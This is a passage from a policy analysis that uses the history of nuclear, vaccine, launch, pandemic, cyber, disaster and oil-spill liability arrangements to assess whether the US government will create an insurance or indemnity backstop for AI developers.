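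The utilities had hardened their position by March 1956, when Searing told a closed committee seminar that Consolidated Edison would build its reactor but would not fuel it until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even begin construction. A year later McCune told the committee that General Electric would stop work on Dresden, a large reactor it was building for a Chicago utility, if Congress did not act that session. All of General Electric's civilian nuclear contracts let it halt work for lack of liability protection, and McCune did not see how any other supplier could decide differently.

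General Electric was much like the manufacturer in the example. It sold turbines, locomotives and refrigerators, and it could have lost all of those businesses because of one reactor accident.

Some people still doubted the threat. Representative Chet Holifield of California pointed out that the companies had campaigned for years to be let into atomic energy and were now asking the government for "a little incentive". An expert panel advising the Joint Committee reported in January 1956 that a lack of insurance would not delay substantial private work for at least two or three years. It regarded a federal program as a last resort. When the bill failed that summer, industry representatives assured the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, that the delay would not hold up their reactors.

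Strauss later told Republican leaders that companies were still investing because they were confident the bill would pass. Their spending is therefore weak evidence of whether they needed the bill. The same problem arose in 2002, when some builders went ahead without terrorism insurance because they assumed Congress would eventually provide it.

In early 1956, staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) advised that the decision on government cover should depend on whether the industry would proceed without it. The AEC did not try to settle the question with technical evidence. According to its minutes, general counsel William Mitchell explained that the staff had drafted legislation on the assumption that companies needed the cover to build and operate reactors. The main evidence for that assumption was the companies' own statements.

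### What insurers could offer

Soon after the 1954 act, companies began asking insurers about limits of $50 million to $100 million, according to *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, an actuarial paper from the period. Insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million. The AEC gave ten insurance executives security clearances to study its records and visit its reactors. In June 1955 they reported that a catastrophe was unlikely but could be worse than anything then known in industry.

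No insurer could carry a reactor's risk alone, so the companies formed three pools in which each member took a small share of the risk of every reactor. By May 1956 the pools expected to offer $60 million to $65 million of cover per site. The insurers thought this unprecedented sum dealt with their part of the problem.

The insurers did not want the government to sell insurance or reinsurance, because it would then compete with them. They preferred an indemnity, paid directly to reactor owners once private cover ran out. The Bureau of the Budget pressed for reinsurance instead, but the Joint Committee chose the indemnity because nobody in the insurance or nuclear industry objected to it.

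### How bad an accident could be

Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, a former insurance executive, led work on the bill with Representative Melvin Price of Illinois. Anderson wanted the government to pay up to $500 million. The committee's staff director, James Ramey, had suggested that figure because it was halfway between zero and a billion. The AEC wanted no limit because nobody could estimate the largest possible loss, but Anderson doubted that Congress would sign "a blank check".

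In May 1956 Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, gave the committee an estimate that seemed to support Anderson. If a mid-sized reactor released all its radioactive material, property damage would be between $50 million and $200 million. But those figures were based on the reactor's heat output, which was about four times its electrical output. In June the AEC sent new figures showing that the worst case could reach $900 million for a plant with Dresden's electrical output. The committee kept the $500 million limit anyway.

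Anderson also asked for a fuller study, and the AEC gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory. Its researchers assumed that a reactor about 30 miles from a major city released half of its radioactive material. In the worst weather they considered, the accident would have killed 3,400 people, injured 43,000 and caused about $7 billion of property damage. With $560 million available from insurers and the government together, victims would have recovered about eight cents on the dollar unless Congress voted more.

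Nobody knew how likely a major release was. Some experts refused to guess, and others put the annual chance for one reactor between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The researchers calculated that, at the most pessimistic of these figures, a hundred reactors would average one such accident every thousand years. If each accident killed 3,000 people, that would average three deaths a year, or roughly a one in 50 million annual chance of death for each American. The researchers warned that the experts' numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

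Strauss used the Brookhaven study to argue for the bill, while Holifield used it to argue that the bill could leave the government liable for several billion dollars. A year earlier, before the study existed, Holifield had warned that an indemnity would let companies take undue risks with public safety. As evidence of the danger, he cited the refusal of "hardheaded insurance companies" to cover reactors fully. Time magazine later wrote that the study's casualty figures had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any other argument. An AI company that wanted a backstop would face a similar problem, since it would have to persuade legislators that its product could cause enormous losses.

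### The bargain of 1957

The indemnity bill first failed because of a dispute over a different issue. In July 1956 House Republicans and coal-state Democrats voted 203 to 191 to send back to committee a bill that would have had the AEC build reactors itself. Democratic leaders, who had wanted both bills, then declined to bring up the indemnity bill before Congress adjourned. The terrorism backstop later stalled similarly, over punitive damages.

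The AEC had approved construction of an experimental reactor between Detroit and Toledo despite its outside safety advisers' unresolved doubts. When the bill returned in 1957, Anderson added amendments that gave those advisers permanent legal status, made their reports public and required a public hearing on every power reactor. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them to get the indemnity for the industry.

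Opposition to the bill was small. Representatives of the AFL-CIO, the labor federation that was fighting the Detroit reactor, objected at the hearings. Its lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, wanted Congress to reject any indemnity that lacked Anderson's safety conditions. Holifield was the only member of the Joint Committee to dissent, calling the bill a substantial subsidy. The House struggled to keep a quorum during the debate and passed the bill on a voice vote. Eisenhower signed it on September 2, 1957, more than three years after McCune first raised the problem.

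### What the original indemnity covered

Under the act, the operator of a large reactor had to buy all the private liability insurance available, which was then $60 million. If an accident cost more, the AEC would pay up to $500 million of the excess. The protection also covered the companies that designed the reactor, built it or supplied its parts, which is why General Electric cared so much about it.

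The act capped liability at $560 million. If claims exceeded that, a court would divide the money among the victims, and Congress could decide whether to add more. The act was both a backstop and a liability shield, because the government paid up to a limit and the public bore any losses above it.

The AEC charged very little for this. Its fee was $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of heat a reactor could produce, or a little under $20,000 a year for Dresden. The private pools planned to charge Dresden $250,000 a year for a much smaller layer of cover. Their minimum rate was $1,000 for each additional million dollars of insurance, so $500 million would have cost $500,000 at that rate. The AEC's fee depended only on a reactor's size, so operators got no reward for running one more safely.

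### How industry replaced the federal money

Congress reduced the government's share as the insurance pools grew. From 1965, each extra dollar of private insurance reduced the federal indemnity by a dollar. A White House memo from the mid-1970s in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library lists the shares as $125 million private and $435 million federal.

In December 1975 Congress required the owners of all large reactors to contribute after an accident at any one of them, up to $5 million per reactor at first. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, these contributions could total $400 million. Private insurance supplied another $160 million, bringing the total to $560 million, and the federal layer for large reactors ended.

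| Date | Private insurance | Contributions from reactor owners | Federal indemnity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1975, before the change | $125 million | None | $435 million | $560 million |
| November 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | None | $560 million |
| 2025 | $500 million | About $15.8 billion | None | About $16.3 billion |

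The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the current maximum contribution at $165.9 million per reactor, including a surcharge. The industry's liability for one accident is still capped at the total, about $16.3 billion.

Some proposals for AI insurance don't account for this change. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, recommends a government-backed system similar to Price-Anderson. That describes the 1957 act better than the act as it now applies to large reactors, where the top layer of money comes from other reactor owners. Under the statute, the NRC must indemnify a licensee only where it requires less than $560 million of private protection, and it requires far more than that from large plants. According to a late draft of the NRC's 2021 report to Congress, federal obligations for large operating reactors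 have "effectively been eliminated" since 1982. Hanson (2021), in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, approved that draft as the agency's chairman.

The NRC still indemnifies small reactors, such as those at universities, and the Department of Energy still indemnifies companies that run its laboratories and weapons sites. The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that it had no adequate alternative to this indemnity. Brown (2021), writing for a group of these contractors, said most could not risk the work without it. More than sixty years after McCune's testimony, nuclear companies were still making the same argument, and the government still accepted it.

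Taxpayers might also have to pay after a very large accident at a commercial plant. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if losses exceed the cap, but it has not committed to an amount. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers only about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. But the severe accidents that plant owners have modeled for the NRC would cause $6 billion to $57 billion in off-site economic damage, and the upper figure is more than three times the present cap.

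Nuclear companies kept running large reactors after the federal layer ended, with the liability cap and an industry pool. Both operators and suppliers have told the NRC that they would probably leave the industry without some limit on liability, so the cap may have mattered more to them than the government's money. An AI industry with similar priorities might settle for a liability shield alone.

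### Swine flu vaccine, 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that scientists thought resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. President Ford announced in March that the government would offer every American a vaccine, and officials wanted to begin vaccinations before winter.

Only four companies could make the vaccine. Their insurers worried about recent court rulings on a vaccine maker's duty to warn patients and said they would not cover a campaign of this size. Many of the roughly 200 million people involved would fall ill by chance soon after an injection and might blame the vaccine. The companies kept producing it in bulk but would not release it without protection.

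Congress resisted an indemnity until early August, when a deadly pneumonia broke out among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Officials feared for a few days that it was swine flu. Tests ruled that out, but Congress passed a bill anyway, and Ford signed it on August 12. The law required people who said the vaccine had injured them to sue the federal government instead of the manufacturer, and it allowed the government to recover its costs from a negligent manufacturer.

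Officials began vaccinations in October and stopped them in December, after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The pandemic never arrived, but more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and the government eventually paid around $90 million on some 4,000 claims.

This is the clearest case of companies halting something the government urgently wanted, since they withheld a vaccine that already existed. It only partly supports the forecast, because the law covered a single campaign rather than creating a standing backstop, and it took the scare in Philadelphia to make Congress act.

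### Childhood vaccines, 1986

By the early 1980s, parents were suing the makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. They believed its whooping cough component had caused seizures and permanent brain damage. Later studies did not support most of the claims about brain damage, but companies still had to defend the lawsuits. In 1984 two of the three commercial makers stopped selling the vaccine, one of them temporarily. Health officials advised doctors to delay booster doses so that there would be enough for infants. By 1986 the remaining large supplier, Lederle, was charging $11.40 a dose and setting aside $8 of that for lawsuits.

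The government wanted to keep children immunized, and states required the vaccine for school. The companies could stop supplying it without losing much money, because vaccines were a small part of their business. Parents' groups also wanted a compensation program, since lawsuits took years and often failed. Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in November 1986.

A family that blames a covered vaccine for an injury must first bring its claim to a federal program, which can pay without proof that the manufacturer was at fault. The family may reject the result and sue, although the act restricts what families can sue for. A tax on each dose, which Congress added in 1987, pays for the awards.

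The program pays from the first dollar of an accepted claim, so it is less of a backstop for extreme losses than Price-Anderson was in 1957. It also came after years of reported injuries, though there was no single disaster. Congress acted because the supply of a vaccine it wanted was shrinking.

### Commercial rockets, 1988

After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, President Reagan took most commercial satellites off the shuttle. His administration wanted American companies to launch them on their own rockets. Those launches would also help keep rocket production lines open for military satellites.

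Three large aerospace companies, Martin Marietta, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, could supply the rockets. Each had a much bigger defense business to lose if a stray rocket hit a city, and they wanted a limit on that risk. Their European competitor, Arianespace, already had such a limit because the French government covered claims above a fixed amount. If the American companies stayed out, satellite owners could buy launches from Europe.

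Congress responded in November 1988 by dividing responsibility for losses into three layers. The launch company insures against the largest loss that regulators consider reasonably likely, up to $500 million for claims by the public. The government may then pay up to $1.5 billion more, adjusted for inflation, if Congress appropriates the money. The company is liable for anything above that.

The promise cost the government less than it seemed to, because a 1972 treaty already required the United States to compensate other countries for damage from rockets launched on its territory. Congress set the program to expire after five years and then renewed it repeatedly. The government paid no claims in the program's first three decades. The loss of *Challenger* changed the government's policy on satellites, but it did no damage to the public and did not drive insurers from the market, so this backstop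 did not arise the way backstops did after the September 11 attacks.

### What gave the companies their leverage

In each case, officials already wanted the activity and would have been embarrassed if it had not gone ahead. A few companies controlled the supply, and most could give up the product more easily than they could survive a catastrophic claim. Insurers had refused cover or set limits that the companies thought too low. Officials could check this with the insurers, which made the companies' refusal to supply the product easier to believe.

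Legislators also needed a reason to help that did not sound like a favor to industry. In early 1956 a nuclear trade group published a study it had commissioned from Columbia University, which argued that the government should ensure accident victims received compensation. The NRC history credits the study with making protection of the public as important a purpose of the bill as protection of companies. Supporters of the vaccine program, including injured families, could make a similar argument.

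All four campaigns succeeded, so they can't show how often companies make such threats and get nothing. They do show that Congress will promise to pay for a disaster before it happens, which one would not expect from the study of voters and disaster relief in the previous section. Few voters paid attention to Price-Anderson in 1957, and the pressure to pass it came from companies that Congress needed.

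### Whether AI companies have the same leverage

For AI, the argument starts with rivalry between the United States and China. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, language close to Gore's in 1956. A government that believes it is in a race has a reason to remove anything that slows its own companies.

Companies that deploy AI could press for a backstop. Many have insurance policies that may exclude AI losses and contracts that let them recover little from the developer. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors, and more than 90 percent wanted insurance designed for AI risks. If hospitals, banks and power companies stopped adopting AI because they couldn't get insurance, they would be in roughly the same position as the utilities in 1956.

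Another argument for acting early doesn't depend on a threat. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) points out that a government cannot credibly promise to do nothing after a major disaster. Since taxpayers carry the risk anyway, they would do better to collect something for it beforehand. Trout proposes that developers of the largest models pay a fee for each training run, based on experts' estimates of the danger, in return for a mandatory federal indemnity. Trout acknowledges that the financial argument fails for an extinction-level catastrophe, because no government could pay. It is a good reason to legislate early for smaller disasters, but few companies will lobby for a scheme that charges them upfront.

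The comparison's main weakness is that AI companies have not waited for cover. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and signed up hundreds of millions of users without a backstop. Business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, according to the same Trout and colleagues report that describes companies slowing down, so worry about errors has evidently not stopped many of them from buying. A developer would struggle to convince Congress that it will stay out of a market where it already has most of its customers.

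A reactor earned nothing during years of construction and posed little danger until someone loaded the fuel, so companies had a natural point at which to stop and negotiate. An AI model can earn money from the day it is released, and a developer that holds one back may lose customers to a competitor within weeks. McCune could plausibly say that every other reactor supplier would make the same choice as General Electric, but no AI company could plausibly say that about its rivals.

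OpenAI and Anthropic also look more like the start-up in the example than like General Electric, since nearly everything they own depends on AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes competition among leading developers as a race for survival and examines whether they could pay for the harm they might cause. A company in that position has less to fear from uninsured claims than from falling behind. Google and Microsoft have large older businesses to protect, as General Electric did, but they too have sold AI widely without a backstop.

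AI companies may have more leverage over work that the government wants done. Since 1958, Public Law 85-804 has let federal agencies indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous work connected with national defense. A developer could refuse a military contract until it received that protection, much as the Department of Energy's contractors say they would. The indemnity would cover only that contract, but Congress would not have to pass a new law.

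The closest parallel to 1956 would be a developer that finished a model the government badly wanted but would not release it without indemnity, like Consolidated Edison with a completed but unfueled reactor. The developer would still have to convince officials that no competitor was about to release an equally good model.

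## The view that no backstop will be enacted

Most of the evidence for the first two forecasts comes from backstops that became law. Many other proposals failed, including some that followed a disaster and some that large industries supported. People who expect no AI backstop think these failures are the better guide.

People who expect no backstop argue that a legislature facing a large uninsured loss usually has easier options than writing one. It can vote money for the victims, make the company that caused the harm pay, or wait for insurers to settle on a price. Any of these relieves much of the pressure without requiring legislators to agree on a retention, a trigger and a premium for an event that may never happen again. On this view, lobbying fails because companies keep operating without the cover they are asking for. A crisis doesn't produce a backstop either, because the government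 has to spend money within weeks, long before anyone has designed one.

### The pandemic bill of 2020

COVID-19 is the main evidence for this forecast. Between January and April 2020, the number of unemployed Americans rose from 5.8 million to 23 million. Many owners of closed restaurants, shops and hotels found that their business interruption insurance, which replaces income while a business cannot open, did not cover losses from a virus.

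On May 26, 2020, Representative Carolyn Maloney of New York introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act (PRIA), modeled on the terrorism backstop of 2002. Insurance Journal's *Lawmaker Details Federal Reinsurance for Pandemic Business Interruption, Event Losses* (2020) reports that insurers could choose whether to join, but those that did would have to sell pandemic cover. The government would start paying once the industry's losses passed $250 million. Each insurer would first bear losses equal to 5 percent of its previous year's premiums, and the government would pay 95 percent of losses above that, up to a total of $750 billion a year.

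For example, an insurer with $200 million of premiums would have a retention of $10 million. If it owed $110 million in pandemic claims, the government would pay $95 million and the insurer $15 million. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Pandemic Response Revenue Replacement Mechanisms*, which compares the rival plans, all insurers together could have owed up to $47.5 billion a year. That would have left about $700 billion for the government to pay. The terrorism program caps combined payments by insurers and the government at $100 billion a year.

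More than two dozen national business and trade associations supported the bill, including groups for retailers, the travel industry and nonprofits. Many of them depended on conventions and wanted the bill's cover for canceled events. Marsh, the insurance broker, also strongly supported it. Its chief executive, John Doyle, told a House hearing that Congress should not wait for the pandemic to end. In 2026, Doyle warned about broad AI exclusions.

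The insurers' main trade groups opposed sharing any of the pandemic risk. They proposed a Business Continuity Protection Program that would let businesses buy government cover for up to 80 percent of their payroll and other expenses for three months. Agents would sell the cover and insurers would help run the program, but taxpayers would bear the losses. Jimi Grande, a lobbyist for one of the groups, said that for insurers a pandemic was "like having 9/11 every day for 60 days or 90 days".

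Two large insurers, Chubb and Zurich, broke with the trade groups and offered plans of their own, and a coalition of policyholders offered another.

| Plan | Insurers' share of losses | Must insurers take part? |
|---|---|---|
| PRIA | A retention, then 5 percent | No |
| Insurers' trade groups, basic cover | None | No |
| Chubb, for small businesses | 6 percent, rising to 12 percent over 20 years | Yes |
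| Chubb, for large businesses | 5 percent, rising to 10 percent over 10 years | No |
| Zurich | 0, 5 or 10 percent, as the insurer chooses | Yes |
| Policyholders' coalition, basic cover | 5 or 10 percent, or support for a shared pool | Yes |

Maloney said the trade groups' plan was "not going to pass", and it didn't. PRIA died in committee with 30 sponsors, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2020* (2020). Maloney introduced a new version in the next Congress, which also failed. It would have run until the end of 2031 (Stewart, *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act Reintroduced in House*).

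### Why insurers did not need rescuing

Insurers wanted a backstop in 2002 because they had just paid tens of billions of dollars for a risk they had not priced. By 2020, most had already protected themselves against pandemic losses. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, ISO wrote a standard virus exclusion for commercial property policies and made it available in 2006. By the end of 2019, about 83 percent of business interruption policies had a virus exclusion and 98 percent required physical damage to the property, according to GAO's *Pandemic Risk* (2023).

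Policyholders filed about 210,000 pandemic claims on these policies between January and November 2020. Insurers paid about 3,600 of them, roughly $420 million in total. Businesses sued insurers in more than 2,300 cases and mostly lost. Legislators in 16 states and Puerto Rico introduced bills to make insurers pay for COVID-19 losses under existing policies, sometimes by striking out the exclusions, but none of the bills passed.

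Insurers did lose money on event cancellation policies. They paid about $6.5 billion worldwide, and afterwards cover for disease became scarce or very expensive in that market. Of the insurance markets affected by the pandemic, this one most resembled the market for terrorism cover in 2002, which helps explain why convention organizers and hotels supported PRIA so strongly. But the market was small, and its customers could not claim that the wider economy depended on it.

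Lenders had no reason to join them. R.J. Lehmann, an insurance specialist at the International Center for Law and Economics, told the House hearing in November 2020 that lenders were unlikely to demand "an insurance product that does not exist", according to Insurance Journal's *What Congress Should Do, or Not Do, to Rescue Businesses* (2020). There had hardly been a market for pandemic insurance before COVID-19 either. Munich Re, Marsh and a modeling company launched an outbreak policy in 2018 but sold it to only one customer.

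ISO's virus exclusion was 14 years old when the pandemic began, so businesses lost very little cover that they had been relying on. AI exclusions could prevent a backstop in the same way if they become common before a disaster.

### Relief arrived first

President Trump signed the largest relief law, the CARES Act, on March 27, 2020, two months before Maloney introduced PRIA. Congress eventually passed six relief laws worth about $4.6 trillion. Small businesses received about $1.2 trillion of this, including $792 billion in forgivable loans from the Paycheck Protection Program.

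The relief helped businesses with losses from the 2020 closures, such as restaurants that had no customers in April and still owed that month's rent. The backstop in PRIA would have paid nothing for those closures because it applied only to emergencies declared from January 2021.

By the November hearing, several members doubted that insurance was the right tool at all. Nobody from the industry would estimate the cost of the cover. Lehmann had helped design the trade groups' plan but now advised Congress to wait. In April he had thought three months of benefits generous, but by November he no longer did. He thought New York could have used up PRIA's $750 billion before the second wave reached other states.

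Lehmann also questioned whether insurers could make a pandemic less harmful. Insurance normally rewards customers for reducing the chance of a claim, but in 2020 claims arose when businesses closed, which officials wanted them to do. Insurers that priced by risk would have charged restaurants, theaters and churches the most and technology companies the least. This objection does not apply to AI, since an insurer could charge less for a system with better testing or closer human supervision, and officials would want companies to make those improvements.

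Representative Trey Hollingsworth of Indiana made an argument about pandemic insurance that does apply to AI. He predicted that in the next pandemic Congress would "pay everybody", including businesses that had never bought the insurance. Owners would notice, and fewer would buy it afterwards. GAO later heard the same concern from insurers and other specialists. Economists call this charity hazard, and Trout lists it among the reasons companies take too little care.

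Two of the 2020 pandemic insurance plans tried to discourage businesses from declining cover and relying on federal aid instead. Under Chubb's plan, a small business that declined had to acknowledge that it would get nothing from the program. The policyholders' plan warned that businesses that declined might also lose other federal pandemic aid. GAO thought Congress would struggle to enforce such a rule while businesses were failing. Few owners would have believed that the government would refuse them aid after the relief it gave in 2020.

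The pandemic was so large that it is only a limited guide to AI losses. Relief for small businesses alone exceeded the roughly $1 trillion of capital that American property and casualty insurers held at the end of 2022, and that capital also has to cover cars and homes. Insurers could have taken only a small part of the risk, so a backstop would have been mostly government spending administered as insurance. An AI failure that cost $50 billion would be much closer in scale to September 11, and insurers could bear a substantial part of it.

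### Britain and France

An industry group led by the veteran insurer Stephen Catlin proposed a "Pandemic Re" modelled on Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer. The Treasury showed little interest. It met the group three times, for two hours in total, according to documents described in Insurance Age's *Pandemic Re*.

The British government reinsured two narrower risks during the pandemic. In June 2020 it announced reinsurance for trade credit insurance, which pays a supplier when a customer fails to pay. In August 2021 it announced a scheme covering live events cancelled because of new COVID restrictions. *Government guaranteed insurance against systemic risk* (2022), from the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent fiscal watchdog, describes both.

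These schemes are a partial counterexample because they show that a government will reinsure losses during a crisis when a particular activity needs the cover to continue. Suppliers already relied on trade credit insurance, and insurers were preparing to cut it back as the suppliers' customers ran out of money. But both schemes were temporary and dealt with the pandemic already under way, so neither gave Britain a standing backstop for the next pandemic.

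France considered the question more seriously. In April 2020 the finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, set up a working group of officials, legislators, insurers and business representatives. The group met six times, according to its report on Vie publique, a French government website. French insurers proposed to pay the first €2 billion of losses a year, with the state's reinsurer covering the rest. The cover could be built into fire insurance, which every French company has, so a business could not decline it and hope for relief.

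But compulsory cover meant a new charge on every company during a deep recession. The Insurer's *France postpones plans for mandatory pandemic insurance scheme* reported that the government postponed the plan because of its cost. Anytime's *Government not in favor of mandatory pandemic insurance* quoted Le Maire as saying in December 2020 that it would be "a mistake to impose new burdens on companies" at such a time. He proposed tax breaks for companies that built up their own reserves.

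French officials had solved the problem that worried Hollingsworth, but their solution made the plan unaffordable. A crisis is a bad time to ask businesses for premiums. Congress avoided this in 2002 by charging nothing in advance, and an AI backstop enacted after a disaster would probably have to do the same.

### Two decades of cyber proposals

Cyberattacks are a different test because they recur. Officials and industry groups have discussed a federal cyber backstop since the 2000s. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel created by Congress, recommended studying one. In June 2022 GAO urged the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency to assess whether catastrophic attacks called for a federal insurance response. The Treasury asked for public comments that September, and the Biden administration promised in its March 2023 cybersecurity strategy to look into a backstop.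 Conferences with insurers and academics followed, but no bill became law.

The Treasury took up the subject again in 2026, when it asked for comments on how well the terrorism insurance program was working. Three of its questions concerned cyber losses. Its report to Congress was due by June 30.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security research institute in Washington, answered that Congress needed a separate program. FDD's *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation* (2025) had already argued for one and proposed attaching it to the renewal of TRIA. Few cyberattacks are terrorism, so TRIA in its existing form would cover only a small part of the risk.

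Under FDD's plan, the government would start paying once the industry's total losses from an event reached a set level, without an official having to certify an attack. Insurers would pay losses up to a fixed amount, called a retention, and a share of losses above it. The government would pay the rest up to a cap, then recover its money through a charge on policies. Insurers would have to share anonymized data about attacks and their victims' defenses. The program would cover only the kinds of loss that cyber insurers already accept, so it would exclude war.

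FDD's economic argument is close to the one for an AI backstop. Three operating systems dominate desktop and laptop computers, and three companies dominate cloud computing, so one flaw can affect most of an insurer's customers. FDD adds that AI models that can find software flaws could shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and a widespread loss.

Even if the economic case for a backstop is strong, one reason no law has been passed is that most cyber losses never reach an insurer, so an attack can do great damage without giving insurers a reason to leave the market. White House economists estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. Claims on American cyber insurers came to about $3 billion in 2023. The figures are for different years, but the gap is large enough to show that victims bear most of the cost themselves.

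Insurers also had time to adjust. Ransomware claims rose sharply in the late 2010s, and some insurers paid out more than they collected in premiums. They raised prices, asked harder questions about security and returned to profit. Global cyber premiums rose from $6.5 billion in 2021 to $13.9 billion in 2022. Insurers also wrote clearer exclusions for war and for failures of infrastructure such as power grids, which removed the losses they least wanted to cover. Most customers accepted the narrower policies, and some insured themselves or went without.

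Few contracts require a company to have cyber insurance, so a company that drops it can usually keep working. FDD supports a backstop, but its comment to the Treasury, *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), acknowledges that terrorism cover had "effectively vanished" before TRIA and that the cyber market was not in that condition.

The worst attacks led to other kinds of government action. In May 2021 ransomware shut down Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the East Coast, and drivers queued at filling stations. The next year Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks. In 2024 an attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, cut off payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the country. Medicare advanced more than $3 billion to hospitals and doctors, and Change's owner, UnitedHealth, lent them about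 $9 billion, neither of which required a standing law.

Those who expect a backstop only after a disaster can fairly reply that no cyber loss has yet been comparable to September 11. Even the NotPetya attack cost far less. Twenty years without a cyber backstop are therefore weak evidence of what Congress would do after a $100 billion attack. They are better evidence against the forecast that industry can obtain a backstop before a disaster, since the proposals had expert support, official attention and a growing industry to promote them.

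TRIA expires at the end of 2027, so Congress will have to consider terrorism insurance anyway. That gives supporters of a cyber backstop an unusually good chance to get one. If Congress adds a cyber program without a catastrophe first, the view that no AI backstop will pass would look much weaker.

### Federal reinsurance for storms and fires

Homeowners' insurance is an example of cover disappearing slowly. Insurers have raised prices and stopped selling new policies in parts of California, Florida and other states exposed to fires or storms. Mortgage lenders require the insurance, so homeowners are in much the same position as property owners were in 2002.

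Proposals for federal support of disaster insurance have failed repeatedly since the 1990s, when the Clinton administration's plan to auction disaster reinsurance fell through. In 2007, two years after Hurricane Katrina, the House passed a bill to support state catastrophe programs with federal loans, but the Senate did not. In early 2024 Adam Schiff, then a California congressman running for the Senate, proposed a $50 billion federal reinsurance program for disasters. Intelligent Insurer's *New bill to create $50bn federal backstop for catastrophe reinsurance* predicted that it would struggle in a Republican House, and it did not become law. The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 cost insurers around $40 billion, and no federal program followed.

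In March 2026 the Hamilton Project, part of the Brookings Institution, published a plan by three economists for a federal reinsurer, US Re. It would sell cover for the most severe natural catastrophes to homeowners' insurers and other reinsurers. The economists argued that premiums had risen by more than the underlying risk and that private reinsurance was expensive and its price unstable. The government can borrow after a disaster, so US Re would not need to hold as much costly capital in advance.

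The insurers' trade association objected the day after the launch. Dave Snyder, one of its vice presidents, said a backstop would shift costs to taxpayers without dealing with poor building codes, inflation or lawsuits, according to Insurance Journal's *Is a Federal Reinsurance Backstop the Answer to Home Insurance Challenges?* (2026). He also said the market was already improving.

The same association had helped write the 2020 plan in which the government would take all the basic pandemic risk. Its positions are consistent if insurers want the government to take risks they cannot insure at a profit and to stay out of markets where they can. Congress made insurers offer terrorism cover in return for federal support, and an AI law might do the same. Insurers may want neither an AI backstop nor that obligation, because exclusions already protect them and they can sell limited policies to the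 customers they choose.

State governments have also reduced the pressure on Congress. Florida and California have insurers of last resort for homeowners whom private companies turn away. Voters elsewhere have little reason to help pay for houses on the Florida coast. AI losses would be less concentrated in a few states, which could make a national coalition easier to form. But insurers' slow retreat from home insurance suggests that losing cover one renewal at a time can cause hardship for years without leading Congress to pass a law.

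### When one company takes the blame

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. Oil flowed from the damaged well for 87 days, closing fisheries and driving away tourists. BP, which operated the well, became the obvious target of public anger.

Federal law limited BP's liability for economic damage to $75 million, not counting cleanup costs, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. The limit soon became politically impossible to defend. BP said it would not rely on it, and in June, after a meeting with President Obama, agreed to put $20 billion into a claims fund. At a hearing the next day, Representative Joe Barton of Texas called the agreement a "shakedown" and apologized to BP. Republican leaders made him withdraw the apology within hours.

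Congress debated making oil companies pay more. One Senate bill would have raised the limit on their liability to $10 billion, and in July the House voted 209 to 193 for a bill that removed it. Opponents said that smaller drillers could never insure against unlimited liability and would have to leave the Gulf. Nuclear companies had made the same argument in the 1950s. It helped stop the Senate from acting, but the drillers did not get a federal promise to pay. The limit stayed in place, and in 2014 officials raised it to about $134 million to allow for inflation.

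BP eventually spent more than $65 billion on the spill, including a settlement of about $20 billion with the federal government and five states. It had little outside insurance and paid by selling assets, suspending its dividend and spreading some payments over many years. Because BP stayed solvent, victims could collect from it, which removed the strongest argument for public money.

A government fund for oil spills already existed. Congress had strengthened it after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, and a tax on oil paid for it. The fund could spend up to $1 billion on one spill and then bill the company responsible, because Congress had designed the money as an advance on what the polluter owed.

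An AI disaster with an identifiable cause could follow the same course. If a model from Google or Microsoft caused $20 billion of damage, the company could probably pay, and a legislator who suggested sharing the cost with taxpayers would be in Barton's position. US officials have already refused requests to exempt AI companies from liability, even though no disaster had made those requests embarrassing.

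The comparison with the Gulf spill fails if the AI developer cannot pay. OpenAI's insurance would cover only a small part of a $20 billion loss, and an AI company could lose much of its value if a catastrophe turned customers against its products. Blame might also be hard to assign. One well caused the Gulf spill, but an AI failure could involve a developer, thousands of deployers and whoever removed the human checks. Courts might take years to divide responsibility, and victims would ask the government for money in the meantime. Their requests would still make relief more likely than a backstop.

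### Can AI insurance grow without a backstop?

If private insurers eventually cover AI well, the main reason for a backstop goes away. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that fears about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point to existing liability policies that cover AI without mentioning it and to the first policies that cover it by name. They argue that cyber insurance began the same way and is now a thriving business worth $16.6 billion a year in the United States alone.

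They also think it is a mistake to treat AI liability as a single problem. A robot that injures a worker raises familiar questions about bodily injury, and courts and insurers can answer them without first deciding how to treat defamation by a chatbot. Insurers could start with the easier categories, as they often have with new kinds of liability.

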